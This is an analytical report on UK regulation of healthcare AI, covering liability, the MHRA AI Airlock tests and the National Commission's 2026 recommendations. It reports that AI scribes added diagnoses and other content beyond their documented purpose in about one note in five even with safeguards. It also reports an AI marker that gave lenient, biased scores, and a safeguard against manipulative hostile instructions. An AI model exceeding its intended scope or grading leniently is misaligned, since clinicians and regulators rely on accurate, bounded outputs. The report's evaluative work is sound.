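Nobody at the three sets of discussions seems to have argued that clinicians should bear all the responsibility, but there is a case for leaving them some. The doctor is the last person who can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and people tend to check more carefully when they will have to answer for the result. The professionals expected to stay accountable. But holding doctors responsible works only if they have the time and information to check. Medical Protection argues that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to control the risk. By that standard, a doctor should answer for overlooking an obvious fracture, but not for errors caused by an update that nobody explained.

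Making the NHS pay is much simpler for patients, who can claim against one organisation that will certainly have the money, without hiring an expert in machine learning. Hospitals also choose which tools to buy and how many staff to put on a night shift, so they control some of the most important risks. The objection, which participants at the March meeting came close to making, is that taxpayers would then pay for manufacturers' mistakes. Manufacturers would also have less reason to spend money preventing those mistakes.

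The manufacturer can correct a fault in every hospital at once, whereas a hospital can usually only stop using the product. Medical Protection expects clearer and fairer liability to encourage safer design, and it wants the government to update product liability law. *AI Arriving?*, an article by the law firm Capsticks, explains that the European Union has already moved in this direction with a revised directive from 2024, which requires member states to strengthen claimants' rights to disclosure by December 2026. Once a claimant has a plausible case, the defendant must produce the necessary documents, and if it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the fracture case, if the supplier had lost its version records, the supplier would bear the consequences instead of the patient.

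Companies can fairly reply that they don't control the hospital's scanner or staffing, and that they would pass the cost of insurance on to the NHS. The second point is weaker, because if riskier products cost more to insure, their prices will be higher and hospitals will have a reason to buy safer ones. A small company with one good product might still be unable to get insurance at all.

Much of the disagreement shrinks if we treat whom the patient claims from and who finally bears the cost as separate questions. The NHS could compensate the patient promptly, then recover a share from the manufacturer based on what each had controlled. Trusts can already try to arrange this by contract, using the logs that the companies proposed, so part of it needs no new law. But a small trust has little bargaining power with a large supplier, and only legislation would give every trust the same rights.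 The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability, including for AI, but Capsticks notes that it is not yet proposing any change.

This arrangement would not help someone who is harmed by following a chatbot's advice at home. No trust would pay first, no clinician would have checked the answer, and the law may not treat the chatbot as a product. The participants in March also raised this case and were uncertain who would be responsible.

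## What did product testing and studies of harm add?

Most of the Commission's evidence was opinion, but two sources dealt more directly with AI products. The MHRA tested or discussed 11 AI tools in its AI Airlock, and the Health Foundation reviewed research on how AI in healthcare can cause harm. The Airlock revealed several places where medical device law is poorly suited to AI. Neither source could show how often AI harms patients.

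### How the Airlock works

The Airlock is a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision without affecting anyone's care. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA's partners were the health department, the NHS AI Lab and Team AB, a coalition of the UK's Approved Bodies.

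The MHRA chose products that might benefit patients, were new in some way, raised a regulatory problem and were ready for testing. About 40 developers applied, and the agency accepted five. One company became insolvent, and the other four finished. Developers paid no fee but had to fund their own studies and find their own data, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

Each project had four stages. The developer and an MHRA team studied the product and the rules that applied to it, agreed a test plan, carried out the tests, and drew up findings and recommendations. Committees that included Approved Bodies, NHS experts and health department officials advised them.

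There were three kinds of test. In a simulation, regulators, clinicians and engineers discussed scenarios in a workshop. In virtual testing, the developer ran the software on real or artificial data. "Real-world" testing placed the product in its intended setting, but nobody used its output to treat a patient. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that this meant using retrospective or synthetic data. This protected patients but prevented the tests from measuring whether a product improved or worsened anyone's health.

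The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, though some testing and analysis continued into the spring. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, and four of them took part only in workshops.

### Can a trusted source stop an AI from inventing things?

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. Like other tools built on a large language model, it could invent a plausible answer, and the standards for managing device risks were not written for that kind of error. AutoMedica tested a partial remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages in a trusted collection, here mainly NICE guidance, and then writes its answer from them.

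Doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o without knowing which one they were using, and evaluators checked every answer. AutoMedica tested two versions:

| Version | System | Answers checked | Hallucinations | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
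| Later | ChatGPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

The early version avoided inventing answers partly by giving none. Even the later version could not answer a question about the "referral criteria" for leg ulcers, though it could answer one about the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs referral. AutoMedica rated these failures as harmless because a doctor cannot act on a missing answer. That rating is too generous if a doctor in a hurry guesses instead.

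Zero hallucinations in 436 answers is a good result, but it does not mean the true rate is zero. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with it at

3 ÷ 436 ≈ 0.7%.

If doctors across the NHS asked 10,000 questions a day, a rate of about 0.7% would produce about 70 invented answers. The MHRA concluded that hallucinations may be too rare to appear before a product is sold, so someone has to check for them afterwards.

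The comparison also makes ChatGPT-4o look more dangerous than it was. In 12 of its 23 hallucinations, the information was broadly correct but the underlying sources did not support it, and only seven involved a factual error. Retrieval does not always work this well. OncoFlow, another pilot product that used it, had a hallucination rate of 3.4%.

### One AI marking another's work

Philips was developing a tool that writes the summary at the end of a radiology report. Testing it properly requires reports on many kinds of patient and disease, but real ones are hard to obtain. Philips therefore had a language model write about 4,000 synthetic reports based on the format of real reports from an American hospital. The regulatory question was whether a company could use such data as evidence, which the 2002 Regulations and the guidance on them do not settle.

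There were thousands of reports, too many to read by hand, so Philips also used a language model to score the summaries. The MHRA calls the resulting problem circularity. If the model that generates the summaries and the model that scores them were trained on similar text, they may be prone to the same errors, and the scoring model will then pass summaries that contain them.

Two radiologists each checked the AI's marks on 70 summaries, making 140 judgements per criterion. They disagreed with its accuracy marks 25% of the time and with its completeness marks 35% of the time. The AI gave high marks too readily, and it gave higher marks to summaries that recommended a next step, even when the radiologists thought the recommendation inappropriate. A company that relied on the AI's marks could end up training its product to recommend unnecessary surgery.

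The radiologists were also an imperfect standard. When they compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, their scores showed almost no significant correlation with each other, perhaps because they had too little training in the scoring system. Philips also planted errors in reports, such as swapping left and right, to test whether the AI marker would detect them. This was the most useful test for a safety regulator, but the published results do not include how many errors the marker detected.

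The MHRA also notes that the American hospital's data had been part of the language model's training data, so the test was not independent, and that Philips did not have time to assess whether its tool's summaries were clinically accurate. In phase 2, the MHRA concluded that AI marking was not enough on its own. This matters for the continuous monitoring that interests the Commission, because AI marking is the cheapest way to check millions of documents.

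### What should an explanation do?

OncoFlow extracts information from cancer patients' records and matches it to treatment guidelines, for use in the meetings where specialists plan treatment. To find out whether a more capable model would be harder to explain, its developer compared simple rule-based software with large language models, using 12,000 anonymised reports from Barts Health NHS Trust in London.

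The rule-based software was easy to follow but could not handle complicated reports. The best language model setup correctly extracted up to 90% of the relevant information. The developer then added explanations. Some showed which facts had most influenced the output, such as whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. The software also set out its reasoning in steps and showed the guideline passages it had used.

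Of 16 clinicians surveyed, 12 called it extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning, and only three were satisfied with a brief summary. But they were asked only what they wanted, so the survey doesn't show whether explanations helped them catch mistakes. A fluent explanation could make a doctor more likely to accept a wrong answer. To test this, researchers would need to give clinicians some wrong recommendations, with and without explanations, and count how many they rejected.

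Participants in the workshop on explanations found that a regulator needs to know how an AI system behaves in general, while a doctor needs to know whether to trust its output for a particular patient. They also pointed out that regulators already accept some high-risk devices that nobody can fully explain. A single rule that AI must be "explainable" would therefore be hard to apply and might be stricter than the rules for other devices.

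### Watching the doctors as well as the software

Newton's Tree tested its monitoring system, FAMOS, with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The system tracks whether incoming images have changed, whether the AI's results are shifting, and how often staff agree with the AI. Very high or rising agreement may be a sign of automation bias.

Agreement stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. The Leeds readers were three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, working in the daytime. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. In its executive summary, the MHRA calls this "a pattern of over-reliance", but in the detailed results, which are interim, it says only that this "may suggest" one.

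The evidence better supports the cautious version. The Glasgow readers might have agreed with the AI more often because they had learned when it was reliable, which would be reasonable. To check this, the researchers would need to know whether the readers had also begun to accept more of its wrong answers. With only four readers at each hospital, one person could have caused much of the trend, and nobody can separate the effect of inexperience from that of night shifts.

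The test showed that a hospital can collect this information with little delay, but not how large a change should trigger an investigation or who should carry it out. A threshold that is too low will produce so many false alarms that staff ignore them, while one that is too high may allow patients to be harmed before anyone investigates.

### The scribe that did more than write notes

TORTUS, an ambient scribe, went through phase 2 because its developer and the MHRA wanted to know when such a product goes beyond taking notes and starts to influence clinical decisions. Signs of content beyond its intended purpose appeared in about 39% of its real-world notes without active safeguards and in 20% with them.

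These figures count notes that go beyond documentation, for example by adding a likely diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right, so they are not error rates. Still, one note in five is a lot for a product whose legal status depends on what its maker intends it to do. The MHRA published the figures in June 2026, a month before its guidance left plain scribes outside device law despite the risk of unintended outputs. The agency could defend that guidance as a reading of the law, but its own test suggests that the stated purpose is a poor guide to what the software does.

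TORTUS also showed that virtual tests can be misleading. One safeguard, which stopped people from manipulating the software with hostile instructions, greatly reduced out-of-scope content in virtual tests. It had no significant effect in real-world testing because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. A second safeguard, which removes hallucinated content, worked in both settings. An Approved Body that saw only the virtual results would have overestimated the first safeguard's effect in real use.

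Other phase 2 products raised measurement problems. Octopath, which examines tissue samples for cancer, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If a regulator treats the pathologists' counts as correct, it will count all the extra cells as errors, even the real ones. DeepX Health, whose product assesses skin lesions, worked on the problem that good average accuracy can hide poor results on darker skin. The UK has little data to check for this.

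NHS England drafted a predetermined change control plan for its discharge summary tool. Under the plan, for example, a new language model could go into use only if it passed checks for invented and missing information. Draft regulations that appeared while the MHRA was preparing its phase 2 report would give such plans a formal legal basis, but only for products that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I software.

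### How the findings reached the Commission

The pilot ended six months before the Commission began, so the commissioners had no part in choosing its products or questions. A month after the Commission's launch, the MHRA wrote in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that it was already passing on the findings, but that the tests were "only a snapshot" of the developers' wider efforts to validate their products.

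Phase 2 ran alongside the Commission. Its workshops took place in February 2026, but the fuller testing and analysis of three products did not finish until April and May, when the commissioners were due to discuss their recommendations. The commissioners could have used early results but had little time to question the final ones.

The commissioners also had other ways to learn of the findings. The regulatory science centres that Denniston and Spinelli run worked closely with the Airlock in phase 2, and Philips and Newton's Tree both sat on the Technology working group. These links helped the commissioners understand the tests, but they also mean that the Airlock was not fully independent of the Commission's other evidence. For instance, Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring, supplied one of the main demonstrations that monitoring works.

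The Airlock is most useful for finding gaps in the rules, because a single product can reveal one. It is much weaker evidence about AI products in general, because the developers volunteered and a careless company would have had little reason to apply. Most applicants were also small firms, and the MHRA saw neither the pilot products' technical files nor the datasets behind the tests.

### What counts as harm?

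The Health Foundation's rapid review, carried out in February and March 2026, looked at how researchers define and classify harm from healthcare AI. It included 16 studies from the 267 records found in a targeted search, as well as interviews with four experts.

The harms affect individuals, communities and society as a whole, and many involve no physical injury. The list includes:

- wrong advice and misdiagnosis;
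- bias and unequal care;
- breaches of privacy and data security;
- less trust between people, and less control for patients over their own care;
- money or staff time going to the wrong place;
- difficulty in establishing who is accountable.

Some of these can arise with any health technology. The review also identified risks more specific to AI, such as hallucinations, behaviour that changes over time, and systems whose aims do not match human values. Harm can also be indirect, for example when false health information spreads.

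The Health Foundation found several existing classifications useful but none sufficient. One common approach separates problems with the evidence behind an AI's output, problems with the fairness of its effects, and problems with tracing who or what caused them. This helps people think of risks they might have missed, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which to deal with first. If one tool exposes the records of 10,000 patients and another delays treatment for three people with sepsis, a classification can put the two cases under different headings without indicating which is worse.

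A broader definition would include more of what matters to patients, but it would take the MHRA beyond what device law covers. Harm also depends on the setting, as the companies at techUK had pointed out, so checking the product alone would miss some harms.

The review had little evidence from real use to help it rank the harms, and the Health Foundation called for better studies that involve patients directly. The review had only four experts of its own, and a rapid search can miss relevant work. But it set out to classify harms, so even a much larger review might not have produced a rate of injury.

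### Why nobody could give a rate

Incident reports are the obvious place to look for actual harm. According to the National AI Commission's minutes, the commissioners had discussed better access to safety data in December 2025, but the published programme of research and engagement did not include an analysis of the reports the MHRA already held. Such an analysis would have cost little compared with a survey of thousands of people, and even a few dozen well-described cases could have shown what tends to go wrong.

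Counting incident reports would not have given a reliable rate of harm. The pilot found that staff and manufacturers do not use the Yellow Card scheme and the manufacturers' reporting system enough, so a low count might only mean that problems went unreported. Participants in an Airlock workshop also feared that if staff reported every disagreement with an AI tool, serious cases could be overlooked.

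Calculating a rate also requires knowing how often people use each product. For example, if the MHRA received 12 reports about a tool that had read 600,000 scans and three about another that had read 30,000, the rates would be 2 and 10 reports per 100,000 scans. The second tool would deserve attention first, despite having fewer reports. Hospitals or manufacturers would have to supply the usage totals.

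The Airlock's third phase could show how to collect better safety data. So could a separate Airlock for AI in mental health, which the MHRA and NICE launched on 23 November 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*. But to estimate how often AI harms patients, the NHS would have to collect the same data routinely from ordinary hospitals and GP practices, including those that would never volunteer for a test.

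## How did the evidence carry into the September 2026 report?

The Commission's final recommendations follow its evidence closely on monitoring. They go further than the evidence on early access to new products and on fines, and they mostly pass the question of liability to other bodies.

The report of 10 September 2026 makes 44 recommendations in three main groups: how to regulate a product throughout its life, how to divide responsibility across the health system, and how to earn trust through transparency. Its central conclusion, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), is that regulation must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide". The Commission argues, as quoted by HTN, that the current rules suit products that are "easier to reliably assess at a single point in time", whereas AI products may change quickly and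 perform differently between settings.

The MHRA describes the recommendations as "grounded in" the research and engagement programme. That is plausible for the set as a whole, but a recommendation that matches a finding didn't necessarily come from it, because the commissioners had discussed several of these ideas before much of the research was finished.

| Area the MHRA asked about | Main recommendations | Evidence pointing the same way | Result |
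|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Clearer definition of a device; better risk classes; advance approval of planned changes | Complaints about Class I in the Call for Evidence; a change plan drafted in the AI Airlock | Direction settled, boundaries left to the MHRA |
| Which products people use, and how | Regular performance reports; more sharing of information | Professionals' accounts of poor tracking; monitoring tests in Leeds and Glasgow | Partly answered |
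| Safety before and after sale | Staged authorisation; continuous monitoring; fines | Strong on monitoring, weaker on early access | Answered in outline |
| Overlap between regulators | Distinct duties for each body; help for providers to judge their readiness | Professionals' and GPs' complaints about unclear responsibilities | Largely passed to health departments and providers |
| Liability | Clearer contracts; talks on redress for patients | Majorities in every group dissatisfied with the law | Mostly passed on |

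### Reform, not replacement

The Commission wants to update the existing definition of a medical device, improve the existing risk classes and strengthen the existing Yellow Card scheme. The patients and members of the public who asked for a complete overhaul in the Call for Evidence therefore did not get one, and the proposals are closer to what most professionals and companies chose.

According to HTN, the Commission wants a risk classification system that reflects clinical risk and the life of the device, addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, and stays proportionate for low-risk products. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which wanted independent checks on nearly all AI in general practice, could support that, and so could techUK, which wanted fewer low-risk tools regulated as medical devices. The Commission agreed with both that the boundaries are in the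 wrong place, but the MHRA still has to decide where to move them.

The Commission was more definite about products that change after sale. It argued that as AI becomes more adaptive, identifying every change before sale will be "more difficult and impractical", and that models need regular upkeep to remain safe. It therefore recommended that the MHRA let manufacturers get a series of changes authorised in advance. The Airlock had already produced a draft plan for such changes to NHS England's discharge tool, and draft regulations to give these plans a legal basis had appeared by the summer. The recommendation endorsed a reform already under way and was one of the easier ones for the government to accept.

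The Commission proposed that the health departments develop an "AI readiness" toolkit for hospitals and GP practices. Providers would use it to judge whether they could deploy a particular product safely, and what risk controls and governance they would need. Those that shared their own methods would get access to a collection of other providers' practices. The proposal responds to professionals who had said that employers expected them to oversee AI without explaining how.

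The weakness is that providers would assess themselves. The Commission criticised self-declaration by the makers of Class I devices because it leaves others with a limited understanding of the risks. A hospital under pressure to cut its waiting list also has a reason to judge itself ready. In March the commissioners had considered a stricter option, formal accreditation of providers.

### Learner plates for new AI

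Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* takes its title from the report's best-known proposal. In Britain, learner drivers display a red letter L and may drive on public roads only with an experienced driver beside them. The Commission wants something similar for new AI products, which might work as follows:

1. A company shows that its product is safe enough for limited use.
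2. A few healthcare providers that have demonstrated enough AI readiness start to use it, with extra risk controls.
3. The company and the providers collect evidence from ordinary care.
4. The regulator uses that evidence to decide whether to grant full authorisation.

The proposal for early access came more from the commissioners' own discussions than from the public. In January they had agreed to move some of the burden of evidence to after sale. The MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that all four working groups had discussed early access before the commissioners considered a paper on it in March. The September report's recommendations included a version of that paper's proposal.

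The Airlock's testing of the TORTUS scribe supports part of the case. It showed that a safeguard that works in virtual tests may make no difference in real-world ones, and more laboratory work before sale would not reveal this. The Faculty of Public Health had also suggested authorising products in steps.

The public's answers are harder to reconcile with staged authorisation, because people in both the Health Foundation's survey and its workshops put evidence or accuracy ahead of speed. Limited use is how one collects good evidence, but the first patients would still encounter the product before that evidence existed.

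How many patients the first stage needs depends on what the regulator wants to learn. Suppose a breast screening tool finds 90% of cancers, and 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. After 12,500 women, the hospitals will have seen about 100 cancers, and the usual 95% margin on the tool's detection rate is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.059,

or about six percentage points either way. That is enough to expose a very bad tool but not to distinguish 90% from 86%. Reducing the margin to about two points takes 1,000 cancers and therefore 125,000 women, at which point the "limited" stage is no longer very limited. Even then, if an ethnic group makes up 5% of those women, only about 50 of the cancers will be in that group, and its margin will be about eight points.

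This matters because the Commission also treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. The Health Foundation's research with the public, published the same day, supports this view. It found that people did not want AI to lead to worse care for any group. A short first stage in a few well-equipped hospitals could meet the demand for speed without answering the question about equity, particularly if those hospitals serve unusual populations.

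The comparison with learner drivers is also less reassuring than it sounds. A learner's plate warns other road users, so by the same logic patients should know when a product is still in its trial stage. A supplier's update can also change an AI product after it has been authorised, whereas people who pass a driving test don't usually change in a comparable way. Supervision must therefore continue after full authorisation, as the Commission clearly agreed.

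### Monitoring and fines

Continuous monitoring has the broadest support of the main recommendations. Most respondents in every large group in the Call for Evidence found the surveillance rules insufficient, and participants in the public workshops and the companies at techUK expressed similar views. The Commission recommended more regular reports on how AI devices perform, and a process for manufacturers to report declining performance and emerging risks.

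The second of these would fill a gap, because current reporting duties depend mainly on incidents, and a slow loss of accuracy may not cause one that anybody recognises. A duty to report the decline itself would apply even if nobody had noticed an injured patient.

However, the performance reports are for AI-enabled medical devices, so the makers of plain AI scribes would not have to produce them unless the new definition brings scribes inside device law. Some companies already check their scribes voluntarily. Dr Satya Raghuvanshi of Accurx told Healthcare Management that the company reviews a random sample of its scribe's notes every month and that clinicians approve every note before it enters the record. How much such an audit can find depends on the size of the sample. If a dangerous invention occurs in one note in 1,000, a monthly sample of 100 notes has only about a 10% chance of containing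 one:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

The Commission also recommended stronger enforcement powers for its host, the MHRA, including financial penalties for manufacturers that break the law. None of the eight policy questions in the Call for Evidence was about penalties. Dissatisfaction with surveillance gives some support for tougher enforcement, but it doesn't show that fines would work better than, say, more inspectors.

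There is still a reasonable argument for fines. Most duties after sale fall on the manufacturer, and a company that neglects them saves money. Suppose proper monitoring costs £100,000 a year and the fine for not doing it is £1 million. If the MHRA would catch only one offender in twenty each year, the expected fine is £50,000, and a cynical company would skip the monitoring to save money. If it would catch one in five, the expected fine rises to £200,000 and monitoring becomes the less expensive choice. The power to fine is therefore much more useful if the MHRA also receives regular performance data, which would make missing or implausible reports easier to spot.

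### Telling patients

Hughes told Healthcare Management that patients wanted to know when AI is used, wanted it to support clinicians, and wanted clear accountability. She said of the report, "That's exactly what our recommendations deliver."

The recommendation on telling patients is more qualified. The MHRA press release describes a "proportionate approach", which implies that the NHS would not have to tell every patient about every use. The case for this is that patients don't need to be told about software that plans nurses' rotas, and that a doctor treating a stroke shouldn't delay to explain how a computer helped to read the scan. If patients were notified of every use, they might also dismiss the notices without reading them, as people do with website cookie banners.

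But the difficult cases are in between, such as a triage system that puts a patient's request at the back of the queue, or an AI scribe that drafts the record of a consultation. A busy practice may think neither is worth mentioning, even though patients may care a great deal about both. If providers decide what is proportionate, what patients are told could vary from one surgery to the next.

Participants in the National Voices workshops had wanted a way to opt out as well as information. The recommendations HTN lists include better transparency in care pathways, more public engagement, clearer communication about safety concerns and educational material, but not a right to refuse AI. An opt-out would be awkward for the NHS because, if a hospital used AI to read all its scans, keeping a separate service for patients who declined it would cost money and might be slower or less accurate. But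 patients who object to AI can do little about it if they are only given information.

The Commission also wants the public to have easy access to information about AI medical devices. This would help journalists, researchers and hospitals considering a purchase. It would help a patient only if she knew which product her hospital had used, so she would need both a public database and a notice naming the product.

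### Liability, mostly passed on

Between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group that answered the Call for Evidence said liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to *AI in healthcare* by the law firm Browne Jacobson. The demand for change was more consistent on liability than on any other subject.

The Commission accepted much of the evidence's account of the problem. It recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" and said they should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the Commission's view that health professionals need to know their responsibilities when they use AI. The main practical remedy is the contract between the manufacturer and the healthcare provider. It should state which risk controls and regulatory commitments each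 side takes on, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

Better contracts would help a hospital recover money from a supplier whose update caused harm. They would do less for the patient, who is not a party to the contract and still has to prove that somebody was at fault.

The Commission recommended that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together health organisations from across the UK to make sure that patients have redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". That wording closely resembles the existing test for negligence. A hospital might buy certified software, train its staff and monitor the results, and a doctor might sensibly rely on an answer that turns out to be wrong and harms a patient. Arguably, everyone's care would have met a reasonable standard. Unless the department's talks go beyond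 the recommendation's wording, that patient may be no better off.

Dr Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomed the report's passage on liability sinks but told Healthcare Management it was "disappointing" that the Commission had made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law.

Medical Protection's criticism is fair, although the doctors it defends would benefit if more liability moved to manufacturers. The result is closer to what the companies at techUK wanted, clarification without legal reform, than to the views of patients or of the lawyers and regulators who met in March. The commissioners may have held back because the Law Commission was already reviewing product liability, and because a body set up to advise a device regulator was not the obvious one to redesign it. They could still have told the government which outcome they thought patients needed.

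### Who welcomed the report, and what they wanted next

Most of the other published reactions were favourable, and many came from organisations that had contributed. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomed regulation over a product's whole life, shared responsibility, and guidance on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and one another. Human factors bear directly on automation bias, which professionals had raised unprompted. Even an accurate warning is useless if it appears after a doctor has closed the patient's file, and ordinary tests of a model's accuracy would not detect that problem.

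The Health Research Authority said it had contributed expertise on research governance and public involvement. It welcomed the report and repeated its request for clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Staged authorisation makes that clarity more urgent, because a hospital that uses a partly proven product and collects evidence for the regulator is doing something very like a study. Patients in a study normally have protections, including rules on consent, that patients in routine care do not.

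The Professional Standards Authority's *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report* (2026) supported the focus on collaboration. The authority has been bringing the statutory regulators together with the accredited registers, which cover practitioners the law does not regulate. These practitioners will use AI too, and a framework built around doctors and hospitals could easily overlook them. Healthwatch England, which represents users of health and care services, published its response a day later.

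Two commissioners commented on what the report could not do by itself. Lawrence wrote for ai@cam that good regulation creates the conditions for innovation, and that the next phase was to build institutions' capability. Dixon told Healthcare Management that policymakers "now need to strengthen the infrastructure to harness AI's potential". Both are right that much of the plan depends on organisations having the staff and data to carry it out.

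### What the government accepted

The government published its response on 6 October 2026. The MHRA summarises it as accepting all 44 recommendations, without adding the common qualification "in principle". Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) also reports full acceptance, with delivery planned across the UK.

Accepting a recommendation commits the government to more in some cases than in others. Accepting fines for manufacturers implies a change that people could check, while accepting that the health department should convene organisations to discuss redress commits it to the meetings but not to a result. The response sets out only initial priorities and next steps, and the MHRA's guides for patients, professionals, providers and industry, published the same day, explain what the recommendations "could mean in practice".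 In the press release that Bone quotes, the government promised, with little detail, to develop a "world-leading agile approach" that supports innovation while maintaining patient safety.

According to HTN, Tallon told a parliamentary inquiry in June, three months before the report, that he expected "big changes" to follow the Commission. He argued that AI would undermine four assumptions behind how his agency and others regulate, the first being that products take many years to develop.

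The promised UK-wide approach will be hardest to deliver in Northern Ireland, because EU device law applies there. Readiness toolkits, training and patient information could be the same as in Great Britain, but the definition of a device and the route to market might differ.

The MHRA's promised guidance on managing changes to AI devices should be easier to produce than its 2027 consultation on definitions and risk classes, because regulators, companies and the Commission already largely agree on what the guidance should do. techUK and the GPs' college have conflicting ideas of proportionate regulation, and the MHRA will have to reject one of them in the consultation.
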